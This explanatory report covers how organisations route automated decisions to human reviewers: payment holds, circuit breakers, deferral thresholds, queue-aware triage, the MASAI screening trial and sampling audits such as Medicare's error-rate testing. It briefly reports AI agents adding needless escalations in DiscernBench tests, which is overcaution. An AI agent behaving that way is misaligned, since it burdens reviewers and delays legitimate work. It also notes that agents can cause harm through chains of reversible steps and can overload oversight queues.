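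Under such a rule, people exercise much of their judgment before the attack. Those who set the criteria programmed into Patriot had months to consider the question that the crew had to answer in a minute. The RAF's board found that the Army had made these criteria very broad, basing them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world when it should have based them on the known threat from Iraq.

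### Safe defaults and delays

When people cannot answer fast enough, an operator can try to give them more time. The simplest way is to have the system take a default action that does little harm while it waits. Stopping is often such a default, but a default that is safe for one machine can do harm when many machines adopt it at once. Waymo's stopped cars blocked ambulances, and the trading firms that withdrew in May 2010 left a market without buyers.

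For payments, a default hold gains time for human review. UK law normally requires a bank to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Under the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer may take until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. It may use the extra time only to contact the customer or another party, such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes.

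Holding the payment extends the time to decide on a customer's £8,000 transfer to a new account from seconds to days. It also gets her off the phone with the scammer, which may help as much as anything the reviewer tells her. But most people whose payments a bank holds are probably not victims. If a bank holds 10,000 payments a day and 5% are fraudulent, it delays 9,500 legitimate payments to hold 500 fraudulent ones.

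Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a delay. Let *q* be the share of held payments that are fraudulent, *s* the share of those that the reviewer manages to stop, L the loss from each fraud and D the cost of delay to an honest customer. Holding payments pays off on average when

*q* × *s* × L > (1 − *q*) × D

With *q* at 5%, *s* at one half and L at £8,000, the left side is £200, so a hold is worthwhile if it costs an honest customer less than about £210. A day's wait costs most car buyers less than that. A family whose house purchase falls through could lose much more, and the bank's software cannot always tell which payment is theirs. A scammer who knows about the hold can also warn the victim to expect it and give them a story to tell the bank.

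### Limits set in advance

A limit that software enforces automatically does not depend on how fast a person can respond. US stock exchanges use such limits, known as circuit breakers, market-wide. According to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, a further fall to 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute halts apply only until 3:25 PM. Separate limits pause trading in a single share when its price moves outside a band around its average over the previous five minutes.

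The market-wide breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the breakers had worked as intended and that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. The group consisted of the exchanges that run the breakers and advisers from the industry, and its findings can't be checked against the same days without halts. Each halt lasted fifteen minutes, which is at least long enough for people to read the news, speak to their clients and change their software's instructions.

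A limit set in advance is still a human decision, made by someone who has not seen the case. Knight had a control that capped an order's price at 9.5% away from the best price on the market. The control did not catch the fault because it did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened, which included the 212 orders. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices. It responded by limiting the hours of that system, changing one of its controls and adding an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC criticised this response as designed only to prevent the same problem from recurring.

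Some lawyers want to write such limits for AI agents. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering each agent and attaching legal terms that software checks whenever the agent acts. The terms would take account of the laws and court rulings in force at the time. They argue that no responsible director could authorise an unpredictable agent without measures to limit and withdraw its authority. The design also makes a person answerable for each agent. They list testing the design in practice as an open question.

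Written terms handle norm conflicts least well, because software can check two conflicting clauses in a millisecond without resolving the conflict. A drafter could add a clause that holds every large first payment to a new account, but it would treat the car buyer and the scam victim the same way, and someone would still have to make the phone call to tell them apart.

### Undoing an action

Another way to gain time is to let the system act but make its actions reversible. After the market closed on 6 May 2010, the exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled trades made at prices 60% or more away from earlier prices. They could do this because buyers and sellers exchange money and shares some time after the trade, which in the US is now one business day.

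Cancelling trades was only roughly fair. A trader who had sold at a price 59% too low got no relief. Another who had bought at a crash price and immediately sold the same shares elsewhere could have the purchase cancelled but still have to honor the sale. People act on decisions as soon as they look final, so the later a decision is reversed, the more harm the reversal does. Knight's trades also gave some investors worse prices than they would otherwise have received, and others better ones.

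When an action cannot be reversed, its victims can sometimes be compensated. A bank can seldom retrieve money that a fraudster has moved on, but since October 2024 UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of scams in which the customer authorised the payment, up to £85,000 per claim. Reimbursement can make up the victim's loss even when the fraud is noticed late, but the thief keeps the money and the bank's other customers may pay for it through higher charges. Neither remedy exists for a missile that has hit an aircraft. The harder an action is to reverse, the stronger the reason to use scarce human time to review it before the system acts.

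### Slowing down when reviewers are full

A hold gains time only while reviewers can keep up with the held cases. The bank in the earlier example has reviewers who can handle 521 cases an hour. If it must answer each case within 30 minutes and a review takes 5, a new case can wait 25 minutes. Reviewers can start about 217 other cases in that time, so once 217 are waiting, a new case will probably miss its deadline.

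When the name-checking service fails and cases arrive at four times that rate, the queue reaches 217 cases in just over eight minutes, so software also has to detect the queue.

The bank can prevent missed deadlines by capping its payment volume at the level its reviewers can support. While it escalates 5% of payments, the cap would be about 10,400 payments an hour, a quarter of the normal number. This would protect every customer whose case needs a person, but would delay tens of thousands of ordinary payments, including the tenant's rent. The bank could instead narrow what the software may do, for instance by refusing first payments to new accounts until the name-checking service recovers. That would stop most of the extra escalations without delaying the rent. Pausing all payments is the most drastic option, and makes sense mainly when nobody knows which payments the fault affects.

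The same choices arise with AI agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that oversight can become overloaded faster than humans can intervene. An operator could slow its agents as the review queue fills, pause them, or withdraw their permission to take irreversible steps but let them continue other work. The last option disrupts the least work when most of what an agent does is easy to undo, such as drafting documents, but an agent can still do harm through a long series of individually reversible steps.

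A cap works only if the operator controls how much work arrives, so it would not work for a Patriot battery, which cannot limit the number of missiles an enemy fires. An attacker could also trigger the bank's cap by flooding the bank with suspicious-looking payments, which would cut off its honest customers. A cap tied to the review queue also rewards the bank for escalating less, because a manager can shorten the queue and lift the cap by raising the escalation threshold. Someone outside the business team therefore has to control the threshold.

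Competition makes voluntary caps harder to sustain. A trading firm that waits for a person's approval will lose the trade to a faster rival, and a bank that slows its payments may lose customers to faster banks. Rules that bind everyone remove this penalty. For example, a market-wide circuit breaker stops all traders at once. Rules can also push towards speed, as the EU's ten-second limit on instant payments does.

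A brake's reach depends on who controls the systems involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that a single organisation governs, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. Knight could have disconnected its own router. Only the exchange could pause the E-mini market, and it could do so because every trader had accepted its rules. If thousands of agents from unconnected companies overwhelm a website's staff, the owner can block them from that site, but nobody can slow them all down.

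## Choosing which cases reach a person

A bank that cannot slow its payments or hire more reviewers has to choose which cases its reviewers see. Suppose its software flags 10,000 payments a day and its 14 reviewers can examine about 1,000 of them. The other 9,000 still get an automatic decision, so the way the bank chooses cases for review matters a great deal.

### Categories and thresholds

The simplest method is to send a person every payment in a fixed category, such as payments above £5,000 to an account the customer has not paid before. Customers can understand such a rule, and auditors can check that the bank follows it. But it treats a payment to a long-established car dealer like a payment to an account opened yesterday, and a scammer who learns the limit can tell a victim to send £4,900 twice. The number of payments in the category is also unrelated to the number of reviewers.

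A confidence threshold uses more information. The software estimates how likely its own decision is to be right and passes on the cases where that likelihood is low. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that recognise characters, published the classic version in 1957 and 1970. Under Chow's rule, a system defers a case to a person when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. If an error costs 1, a review costs *c*, and the system's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, then deciding automatically costs 1 − *p* on average. The system should therefore defer when

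1 − *p* > *c*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*

With a review cost of 0.2, the system decides alone only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to illustrate that the system doesn't need an exact probability. It would decide alone at either 88% or 96%, so it only has to determine whether each case is above 80%.

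For a yes-or-no question, the rule produces two thresholds. At the same review cost, the bank would release payments with less than a 20% chance of being fraudulent, refuse those above 80%, and send the rest to reviewers. These thresholds are symmetrical only because both errors cost the same, which is rarely true of payments. Suppose that releasing a fraudulent payment loses £8,000, refusing an honest one does £200 of harm, and a review costs £5. If the chance of fraud is *f*, releasing the payment costs *f* × £8,000 on average and refusing it costs (1 − *f*) × £200. A review that always finds the right answer is worthwhile when both figures exceed £5, so when *f* is between about 0.06% and 97.5%. Releasing and refusing cost the same when *f* is 2.4%, so a bank that sent reviewers only the payments near 50% would miss most of the cases worth checking.

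Chow's rule depends on figures that a bank seldom has. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody knows the exact probabilities in practice, and that the costs of errors are usually unknown too. A system's confidence can also be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had language models answer each question 20 times and used the level of agreement as a confidence score, which was informative on two sets of mathematics problems but almost useless on a set of medical questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right 79% of the time and a smaller one 68%, yet a threshold of 95% agreement would have sent none of those answers to a doctor. Both models are far smaller than the leading systems, which may judge their own accuracy better.

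The rule also takes the cost of a review as given. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets this cost vary from case to case, so that a long phone call counts for more than a glance at a file. But £5 is the right figure only if the bank can buy as many reviews as it likes at that price. With 14 reviewers, examining one payment means leaving another unexamined, and the figure should reflect the loss that could result.

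### Ranking by the value of a review

When the number of reviews is fixed, the bank gets the most from them by ranking cases on

value of review = chance that the reviewer changes the outcome × loss avoided ÷ minutes needed

and working down the list until the reviewers run out of time. Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 flagged payments are small. A reviewer would change the decision on 40% of them, with £50 at stake each time, so each review is worth £20 on average. The other 2,000 payments are large. A reviewer would change only 5% of those decisions, but with £5,000 at stake each review is worth £250. If every review takes the same time, the 1,000 reviews produce very different results depending on the method of triage.

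| Method of triage | Small payments reviewed | Large payments reviewed | Decisions changed | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By uncertainty | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | £20,000 |
| At random | 800 | 200 | 330 | £66,000 |
| By value | 0 | 1,000 | 50 | £250,000 |

Triage by uncertainty picks the small payments, because the software is close to guessing on those. It saves less than a third of what a random draw would save. Reviewers overturn 40% of the decisions they see under this method, the highest rate of the three, so a manager who judged the fraud desk by its overturn rate would choose the worst method.

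The time each review takes can reverse the ranking. If reviewers could settle a small payment in 2 minutes by text message but needed 30 minutes on the phone for a large one, reviewing the small payments would be worth £10 a minute and reviewing the large ones about £8.30. The bank should then start with the small ones.

Whichever group the reviewers check, the errors in the other go uncorrected. Under triage by value, the bank makes about 3,200 wrong decisions a day on small payments, which together cost its customers £160,000. When reviewers would overturn 40% of the decisions in a category, it is usually better to change the software's rule for that category, for example by having it ask the customer one more question before deciding.

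Large online platforms already rank the cases that people review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) summarises two papers from 2021 and 2022 on how Meta, the owner of Facebook, does this. Meta's software removes posts that are unambiguously harmful. Other posts enter a queue when a user reports them or a classifier marks them as possible violations. Within each queue, the software ranks posts by how many people will probably see them, how severe the violation probably is, and how long the review will take.

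### Putting a price on a duty

When a customer is about to send £8,000 to a thief by mistake, pounds are a fair measure of the potential loss. The formula is harder to apply when she understands that she is probably dealing with a scammer and still wants to pay. Overruling her takes away some of her authority over her own money, and that loss has no recorded value in pounds. The software cannot rank her case until someone enters a figure for that loss.

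Suppose the bank has refused her payment, and a reviewer would release it half the time. If the bank counts the wrong of overruling a customer as a £50 loss, reviewing her case is worth £25. That is far below the £250 for reviewing a large payment, so no reviewer will see her case. If the bank sets the loss at £1,000, the review is worth £500 and her case goes to the front. Whoever chooses the number therefore decides much of the conflict before any reviewer looks at it. That person may be an analyst adjusting a ranking formula who does not think of it as a moral decision.

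In the 2022 paper on Meta's practice, the software tries to maximise the total score of the posts that people review. A post's score is its severity multiplied by the sum of its predicted views and a constant. Harmless posts have a severity of zero, so a review that finds a post harmless adds nothing to the total. The score therefore includes the value of protecting users but not the value of letting them speak. Meta may give weight to wrongful removals elsewhere, for instance when users appeal. Lykouris and Weng count losses to both safety and speech in their own model.

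A bank is a poor judge of how much weight to give missed fraud and wrongly refused payments, because it has a stake in the answer. UK payment firms must reimburse most victims of scams, so a lost £8,000 costs the bank money, while wrongly refusing an honest customer's payment loses it only some goodwill. Left alone, it would probably give a lot of weight to fraud and almost none to overruling customers. A regulator or Parliament has a better claim to set the terms, and Parliament has already set some by limiting how long a bank may delay a suspicious payment, and on what grounds.

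The customer also has a claim to decide which payments are held, since the bank owes both duties to her. She could tell the bank in advance to hold any payment above £1,000 until she has spoken to someone, or never to hold a payment. A scammer might talk her into loosening that setting, so such a change should take effect only after a few days. This does not work on an online platform, because the person who writes a post and the people it harms are different, and neither can waive a duty owed to the other.

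A quota implies a price without stating one. Meta's system can give each queue a percentage of reviewers' time so that none is neglected, and the bank could likewise reserve 300 of its 1,000 daily reviews for small payments. Moving 300 reviews from large payments to small ones gives up £230 per review, or £69,000 a day, so the bank would be treating whatever it gains in fairness as worth at least that much. The advantage of a quota is that a board or a regulator can debate it without having to say what a customer's autonomy is worth in pounds.

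### Taking the queue into account

Lykouris and Weng's method takes account of the state of the queue when a case arrives, which a fixed threshold and a daily ranking both ignore. Their paper belongs to learning to defer, a field that studies how software can learn when to leave a decision to a person. They chose content moderation because of its volume. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

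In their model, the software immediately keeps or removes each new post, and that decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it. The software also decides whether to add the post to the review queue. It can detect only a post's type, such as a video with certain features, not how harmful the particular post is. A reviewer can see the harm, which is positive for a harmful post and negative for one that benefits its readers.

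Without review, the software either keeps every post of a type or removes them all. Keeping them allows the harm done by the bad posts, while removing them gives up the benefit of the good ones. The software chooses the option with the smaller average loss per post, *r*, for each period that the post would attract readers. If a post would attract readers for ℓ periods, the average loss from leaving it unreviewed is *r* × ℓ.

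A type of post can look safe on average and still deserve more attention than a borderline one. Suppose posts of one type are equally likely to do 0.2 of harm or 0.2 of good. They average zero, exactly on the border, but a wrong decision matters little, so *r* is 0.1. Posts of another type do 2 of good nine times out of ten and 8 of harm the tenth time. They average 1 of good, so the software keeps them all, and *r* is 0.8. Reviewing a post of the second type saves eight times as much, but a rule that escalates posts whose average falls between two fixed thresholds would send reviewers the first type.

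Admitting a post has a cost as well. The automatic decision stays in force while the post waits, so the post loses *r* in every period until a reviewer reaches it, and it makes later posts wait longer. By Little's law, the total time that posts spend waiting equals the length of the queue added up over all periods. Lykouris and Weng therefore use the number of posts of the same type already waiting, Q, as an estimate of the harm that one more would do. The software admits a post when

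β × *r* × ℓ ≥ Q

β sets how readily the software adds posts to the queue. Lykouris and Weng choose 1 ÷ √(Kℓ), where K is the number of types and ℓ is the longest lifetime of any post. With two types and lifetimes of 5,000 periods, β is 0.01. If posts of one type are equally likely to do one unit of harm or one unit of good, *r* is 0.5, and the software admits a new one as long as no more than 25 are waiting. If 95% of the other type are harmful, *r* is 0.05, and the software stops admitting them once three are waiting. The next available reviewer takes the oldest post from the type with the largest queue, adjusted for how quickly reviewers can handle each type.

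Lykouris and Weng compare this rule with two simpler policies in a setting where one post arrives in every period and a reviewer needs two periods on average to examine it. Reviewers can examine at most half the posts, so even an ideal policy loses half of *r* × ℓ per post. An AI-only policy sends nothing to reviewers and loses the full *r* × ℓ. A human-only policy sends every post, and its queue grows by one post every two periods. Eventually posts wait longer than their lifetimes, and reviewers spend their time on posts that nobody reads any more. In the long run, the human-only policy does about as badly as the AI-only one.

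If posts attract readers for 100 times as long, the extra loss from either simple policy can grow a hundredfold, while the upper limit that Lykouris and Weng prove for their rule's extra loss grows only tenfold. They also simulated 500,000 periods in which staffing switched between nine reviewers and two. Their rule stayed close to the ideal policy and did much better than one that adjusted to arrivals and staffing but ignored the actual queue. These results assume, among other simplifications, that reviewers never err and that the software knows how long each post will attract readers.

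Saketos and colleagues apply the same idea to language models that pass questions to experts. Their result amounts to Chow's rule with a penalty for review that rises with the backlog. In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for an expert's review, so Chow's rule alone would send an expert any question the model has less than a 75% chance of answering correctly. Adding the penalty for delaying other questions lowers that threshold to at most about 69%, and it falls further as the queue grows. The queue holds at most eight questions, and when it is full the model has to answer new ones itself, however low its confidence.

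A bank with such a rule would respond within minutes if its name-checking service failed, without waiting for a manager to notice. But a customer whose payment would have gone to a reviewer on Tuesday might be refused automatically on Wednesday because of a fault that has nothing to do with her. This is a sensible use of reviewers' limited time if the aim is to catch fraud. It is harder to defend if she has a claim to have a person choose between the bank's duties, because a long queue does not weaken that claim.

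### Learning only from reviewed cases

The software also learns from reviewers' decisions. If it learns only from reviewed cases and also chooses which cases people review, its errors on the other cases can go uncorrected indefinitely.

Lykouris and Weng construct an example with texts and videos. Texts are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, while 95% of videos are harmful. The videos begin to arrive only after a long queue of texts has formed, and texts stay in circulation for much longer, so a mistake about a text matters more. The software favors types of content it is uncertain about when choosing what to admit for review, a standard technique to encourage learning. Even so, the queue of texts is always longer than the queue of videos, so reviewers never reach a video. With no data on videos, the software estimates their average harm at zero and leaves them all up. In a simulation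 of 100,000 periods, reviewers examined no videos.

Their remedy is a separate queue that holds one post, which reviewers check before any other. The software fills it with a post whose type it cannot yet confidently classify as harmful or harmless. In the simulation, this was enough for the software to learn early that the videos were harmful. Saketos and colleagues found a similar problem. When a system accepts a language model's answer, nobody checks it, so a lucky early run can make a confidence level look reliable, and the system then stops collecting the evidence that would correct the error. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming that accuracy is low until enough expert reviews show otherwise.

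The bank runs the same risk if reviewers see only large payments. A scam that takes £900 at a time could spread for months while the software learned nothing about it. Random checks on payments the software never flagged would also uncover the scam, but many of those checks would find nothing.

### Triage in breast screening

The best evidence that triage can work comes from medicine. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how two radiologists read every mammogram in many European screening programmes, which means examining hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial in Sweden, which tested whether software could decide which mammograms need the second reader.

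Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Reading every image once instead of twice would cut the workload by 50%, so 44% is close to the most this design could save.

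The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Triage might increase the number of cancers found at screening and still be unsafe, if the software steered attention away from the dangerous ones. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so this is not proof that AI support reduced interval cancers. An increase of more than 18% is unlikely, however, and the researchers had set a limit of 20%. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

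This is strong evidence that software can direct expert attention well, but it has two limits when applied to escalation. The software both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from triage. More importantly, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, so MASAI did not test leaving cases with no human reader, as the bank wants to do with 99% of its payments.

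*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* suggests what might happen if it had. The study ran two versions of the trial's software on earlier mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the interval cancers. Some of those were probably invisible at the time of screening. Even so, the improvement came in cases that people were already catching. Software can also add human review instead of reducing it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which software acted as a third reader and could send an image to a panel of doctors even when neither radiologist had picked it out.

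The bank could run a similar trial on fraud, because it eventually finds out which payments were fraudulent. It could not run one on cases where a customer knows about the scam and wants to pay anyway. If she loses the money, the bank can confirm that the payee was a thief, but it still doesn't know whether it should have overruled her. Nobody can therefore calculate a triage system's sensitivity for cases like hers. The bank could ask two reviewers to decide such cases separately. Frequent disagreement would suggest a real conflict of values, but agreement would not prove them right, since both learned the job at the same bank.

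MASAI also involved a value judgment. By choosing a limit of 20%, the researchers decided that up to about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women would be acceptable. Screening data could not have determined the right limit. The researchers set it in the trial's protocol before they saw the results, which is better than leaving the choice to a ranking formula.

### Conflicts that software does not recognise

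Every method so far starts from cases that the software has flagged, or at least scored correctly. But a system cannot escalate a conflict that it does not detect. Suppose that a customer sends £400 a month to her partner, who controls her money and checks her phone. The payee is familiar, the amount never changes, and the software is correctly 99.9% sure that the payment is not fraudulent. The bank may still have a duty to protect her that conflicts with its duty to carry out her instructions, and a fraud score does not measure that conflict. A confidence threshold escalates a payment only when the software is unsure whether it is fraudulent, so this one would not reach a person.

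Suppose that 2,000 of the bank's million daily payments involve a real conflict between duties, and the 10,000 payments the software flags include half of them (a recall of 50%). If reviewers see a random 1,000 of the flagged payments, they see about 100 of the conflicts, or 5%. With a perfect ranking, they would see all 1,000 flagged conflicts, or 50%. No ranking of the flagged payments can do better, because the software didn't flag the other 1,000 conflicts.

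The objection goes deeper, because recognising a conflict is itself a moral judgment. To apply the formal definition of a norm conflict, a system must already have a list of duties and be able to tell which of them apply. To recognise that the £400 payment raises a question of coercion, the software would need much of the understanding that the bank relies on human reviewers to provide. If the software had that understanding, the bank would need the reviewers less.

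The problem is not entirely circular, because noticing a problem is often easier than solving it. A junior nurse may see that something is wrong with a treatment plan and call a doctor without knowing what the doctor should do. Engineers could train software in a similar way, on cases that people have found troubling. But the examples would come mostly from cases that people had reviewed, which is the same problem as with the unseen videos. Looser detection can also add needless escalations, which rose sharply in the *DiscernBench* tests once specialist agents looked for hidden harm and other risks.

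It is hard to know how often real systems miss conflicts of values, because a missed conflict isn't recorded as one. The closest evidence is from Saketos and colleagues, who measured confident wrong answers, but those were errors of fact.

Some triggers do not require the software to recognise a moral conflict. One type depends only on the stakes, such as whether a payment would take most of a customer's savings or could not be reversed by the bank. An £8,000 transfer that would empty an account would set off this type of trigger. A trigger on the yearly total sent to one person might also catch the £400 payments, but it would flag many people who pay their share of the rent to a partner. Stakes triggers would miss an abusive former partner who sends a woman a penny at a time with a threat in each payment reference, because the amounts would never reach any limit.

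She could report those payments herself, and requests from the people affected are the other main remedy. Facebook already uses them when a user's report puts a post in the review queue. A request can bring in facts the bank does not have and objections its engineers never thought of. Requests take little processing, although organised groups can flood a queue with false reports. But people ask for help only when they know something is wrong. The customer on the phone with the scammer believes he is protecting her, so she will not ask for a reviewer, and the bank has to rely on the stakes trigger.

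Together, the two kinds of trigger cover many conflicts that a fraud score would miss. They may still miss the woman whose partner controls her money, because her payments are modest and asking for help could put her in danger. A bank could reach some people like her by asking charities that work with abuse victims which patterns to look for, and by letting a relative or a branch employee request a review for a customer. Someone would have to recognise each problem before the bank could add a pattern for it.

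## Checking a sample of decisions afterwards

A bank can find problems that its triage misses by checking a random sample of decisions after they have taken effect. This sampling audit estimates how often the software is wrong, at a cost that barely rises with volume, but it isn't meant to catch every case that needs a person.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose that a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, and an auditor checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *p* of landing on a correct decision, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

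1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the bank's software gets 0.1% of its 1,000,000 daily payments wrong, it makes 1,000 errors a day. Auditors who check 3,000 of those payments have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. On average they find three and leave 997 uncorrected. They can therefore use the sample to supervise the bank's policy, but they help few of the customers affected by errors.

A sample with no errors also puts a likely upper limit on the error rate. By the rule of three, an auditor who checks *n* decisions and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the error rate at which a sample would have no errors 5% of the time. After 3,000 checks without an error, the limit is 0.1%, which at the bank's volume still allows 1,000 wrong payments a day.

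Small samples support much weaker claims. In Oklahoma, auditors checked 288 payment claims and 125 people's eligibility for Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. They found one error, in a payment claim, and the state reported an error rate of 0.15% against a national average of 6.12%, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma reports one of the nation’s lowest Medicaid payment error rates* (2026). By the rule of three, finding no errors in 125 eligibility checks shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 2.4% of enrolments were wrong. At the time, the state's attorney general was investigating how the Medicaid agency had handled an alleged fraud in which a crime ring is believed to have falsely enrolled thousands of people. If 5,000 of a million members were false enrolments, 125 random checks would miss all of them more than half the time. The ring may also have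 operated outside the period that the auditors reviewed.

Neither formula contains N, the total number of decisions, so a random sample of 3,000 gives as much information about 10,000,000 payments as about 1,000,000. Escalating 1% of payments takes ten times as many reviewers at the higher volume, but checking 3,000 payments a day at five minutes each takes 42 people at either volume. If the bank spreads the 3,000 checks over a month, two people can do them.

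The estimate is rough, however. If the auditors find three errors, the true number could plausibly be from about 200 to 2,900 a day. If a software update doubled the error rate, about 15% of samples would still contain three errors or fewer, so the bank might need several samples to notice.

An audit can also estimate the software's recall, but only if it includes unflagged payments. In the earlier example, the software missed 1,000 of the day's 2,000 conflicts between duties, so its recall was 50%. A random sample of 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged payments would contain about three of the missed conflicts. From those three, the bank would estimate that the software misses about 1,000 a day and that its recall is about 50%, although the true recall could lie between 26% and 83%.

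The auditor still has to recognise a conflict, and the customer's monthly £400 payment to her controlling partner looks ordinary in the file, just as the software classes it as ordinary. The auditor would have to talk to her to find the conflict.

### Checking risky decisions more often

Auditors can find more errors with the same effort by dividing decisions into groups, called strata, and checking a larger share of the riskier groups. For example, the bank could check 1,000 of its 10,000 first payments to new accounts and 2,000 of the rest.

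| Group | Payments | Checked | Errors found | Payments each check represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First payments to new accounts | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| All other payments | 990,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 495 | 495 |

The auditors find 51 errors where a simple random sample would have found about three, which gives the bank far more to learn from. But applying the raw share, 51 out of 3,000, to all payments would give 17,000 wrong payments a day, which is too high. To correct for the uneven checking, the auditors multiply the errors found in each group by the number of payments each check represents. This gives an estimated total of 995, or about 0.1% of all payments.

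Half of that total comes from one error the auditors found among the ordinary payments. If they had found none, the estimate would have been 500, and if they had found two, 1,490. A sample designed to find as many errors as possible therefore differs from one designed to estimate the error rate, and the bank has to decide how much of each it wants.

Reweighting works only if every payment had a known, nonzero chance of selection. If auditors look only at payments that customers complained about, they cannot use that sample to estimate the error rate among the others.

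### Harms too rare to sample

Suppose one payment in a million causes a loss of £1 million, for instance by emptying a charity's account. This would happen about once a day. A daily sample of 3,000 payments would have a 0.3% chance of including that payment, so auditors would see about one such case every 333 days and miss the rest. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one within a year, they would have to check about 8,200 payments a day, which would take 114 people.

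The estimates would also be useless for planning. On nearly every day, the estimated cost of this harm would be zero. On the rare day when the sample included the payment, it would be counted as 333 payments, and the estimated loss for that day would be £333 million. The estimates would average out to the true £1 million only over many years.

A sample can miss rare harms. Checking every payment above £500,000 would solve this when large payments are the danger, but many rare harms have no feature that identifies them so easily. An audit also covers only conditions that have already occurred. Auditors could have checked every order that Knight Capital sent in July 2012 without finding one from Power Peg, an old function that did not start running until 1 August. A limit that stops the software protects against harms like that better than any number of later checks.

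### How Medicare audits its payments

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. Under traditional fee-for-service Medicare, the government pays hospitals, doctors and suppliers for each service they provide. This cost nearly $481 billion for about 34 million people in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Recommends Changes to CMS Medicare Fraud Risk Process* (2026). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, estimates the programme's error rate each year from a stratified random sample of claims, as its *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* describes.

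Reviewers examined 37,651 claims totaling $281.7 million in Medicare payments for fiscal year 2025, according to CMS's *2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data* (2025). From these, CMS estimated that 6.55% of all the money it paid, or $28.83 billion, was improper. That implies total payments of about $440 billion, so the reviewers checked about 64 cents of every $1,000 paid.

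CMS samples unevenly on purpose. Claims for medical equipment and supplies made up 23% of the sample but only about 2% of spending, and they had by far the highest estimated error rate, 24.12%. Within some groups, CMS also divides providers by profile scores to check enough of those more likely to bill improperly. It then weights each result by the number of claims it represents and adjusts the totals to match known spending. The weighting matters a great deal because hospital inpatient claims accounted for 73% of the money in the sample but only about a third of Medicare's spending.

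The error rate also depends on whether it measures claims or money. Reviewers found errors in 36% of the inpatient claims they checked from skilled nursing facilities, which care for people after a hospital stay, but CMS estimated that 11.8% of the money paid to these facilities was improper. Many errors affect only part of a payment, and the 36% is not adjusted for uneven sampling.

An improper payment is one that breaks the programme's rules, even if the amount is correct and there is no fraud. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes most improper payments across its programmes to paperwork that was insufficient for a reviewer to tell whether the payment was proper. The improper payment rate can also miss fraud, since a provider that bills for an invented treatment and forges the records may pass the review. CMS acknowledges that its reviewers may have missed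 some fraud.

An agency that measures one kind of error every year may neglect others. According to ExecutiveGov, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS's main process for ranking weaknesses in Medicare scored the chance of an improper payment but not the chance of fraud. The department that oversees CMS rejected the recommendation to add full fraud risk assessments to that process.

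A provider whose claim is sampled normally has 45 days to send its records. If they do not arrive, the auditors assume that the provider never delivered the service and count the claim as an error, and Medicare's contractor seeks the money back, according to *CERT Review Process* by Noridian, one of those contractors. Providers can appeal, as they can against any other denial, according to *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*, a page by CGS, another contractor. Some payments are also too low, and CMS estimated these underpayments at about $957 million.

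The audit's larger consequences are for the programme. US law sets a 10% threshold for compliance, and the 2025 rate was below it for the ninth year in a row. CMS can also use the breakdown by type of service to decide where to act. The rate for skilled nursing facilities fell in 2025 from 17.2% a year earlier (Ciolek, 2026, *CMS Issues CERT Medicare Claims Error Rate for 2025*), but the audit alone cannot show whether CMS's efforts caused the fall.

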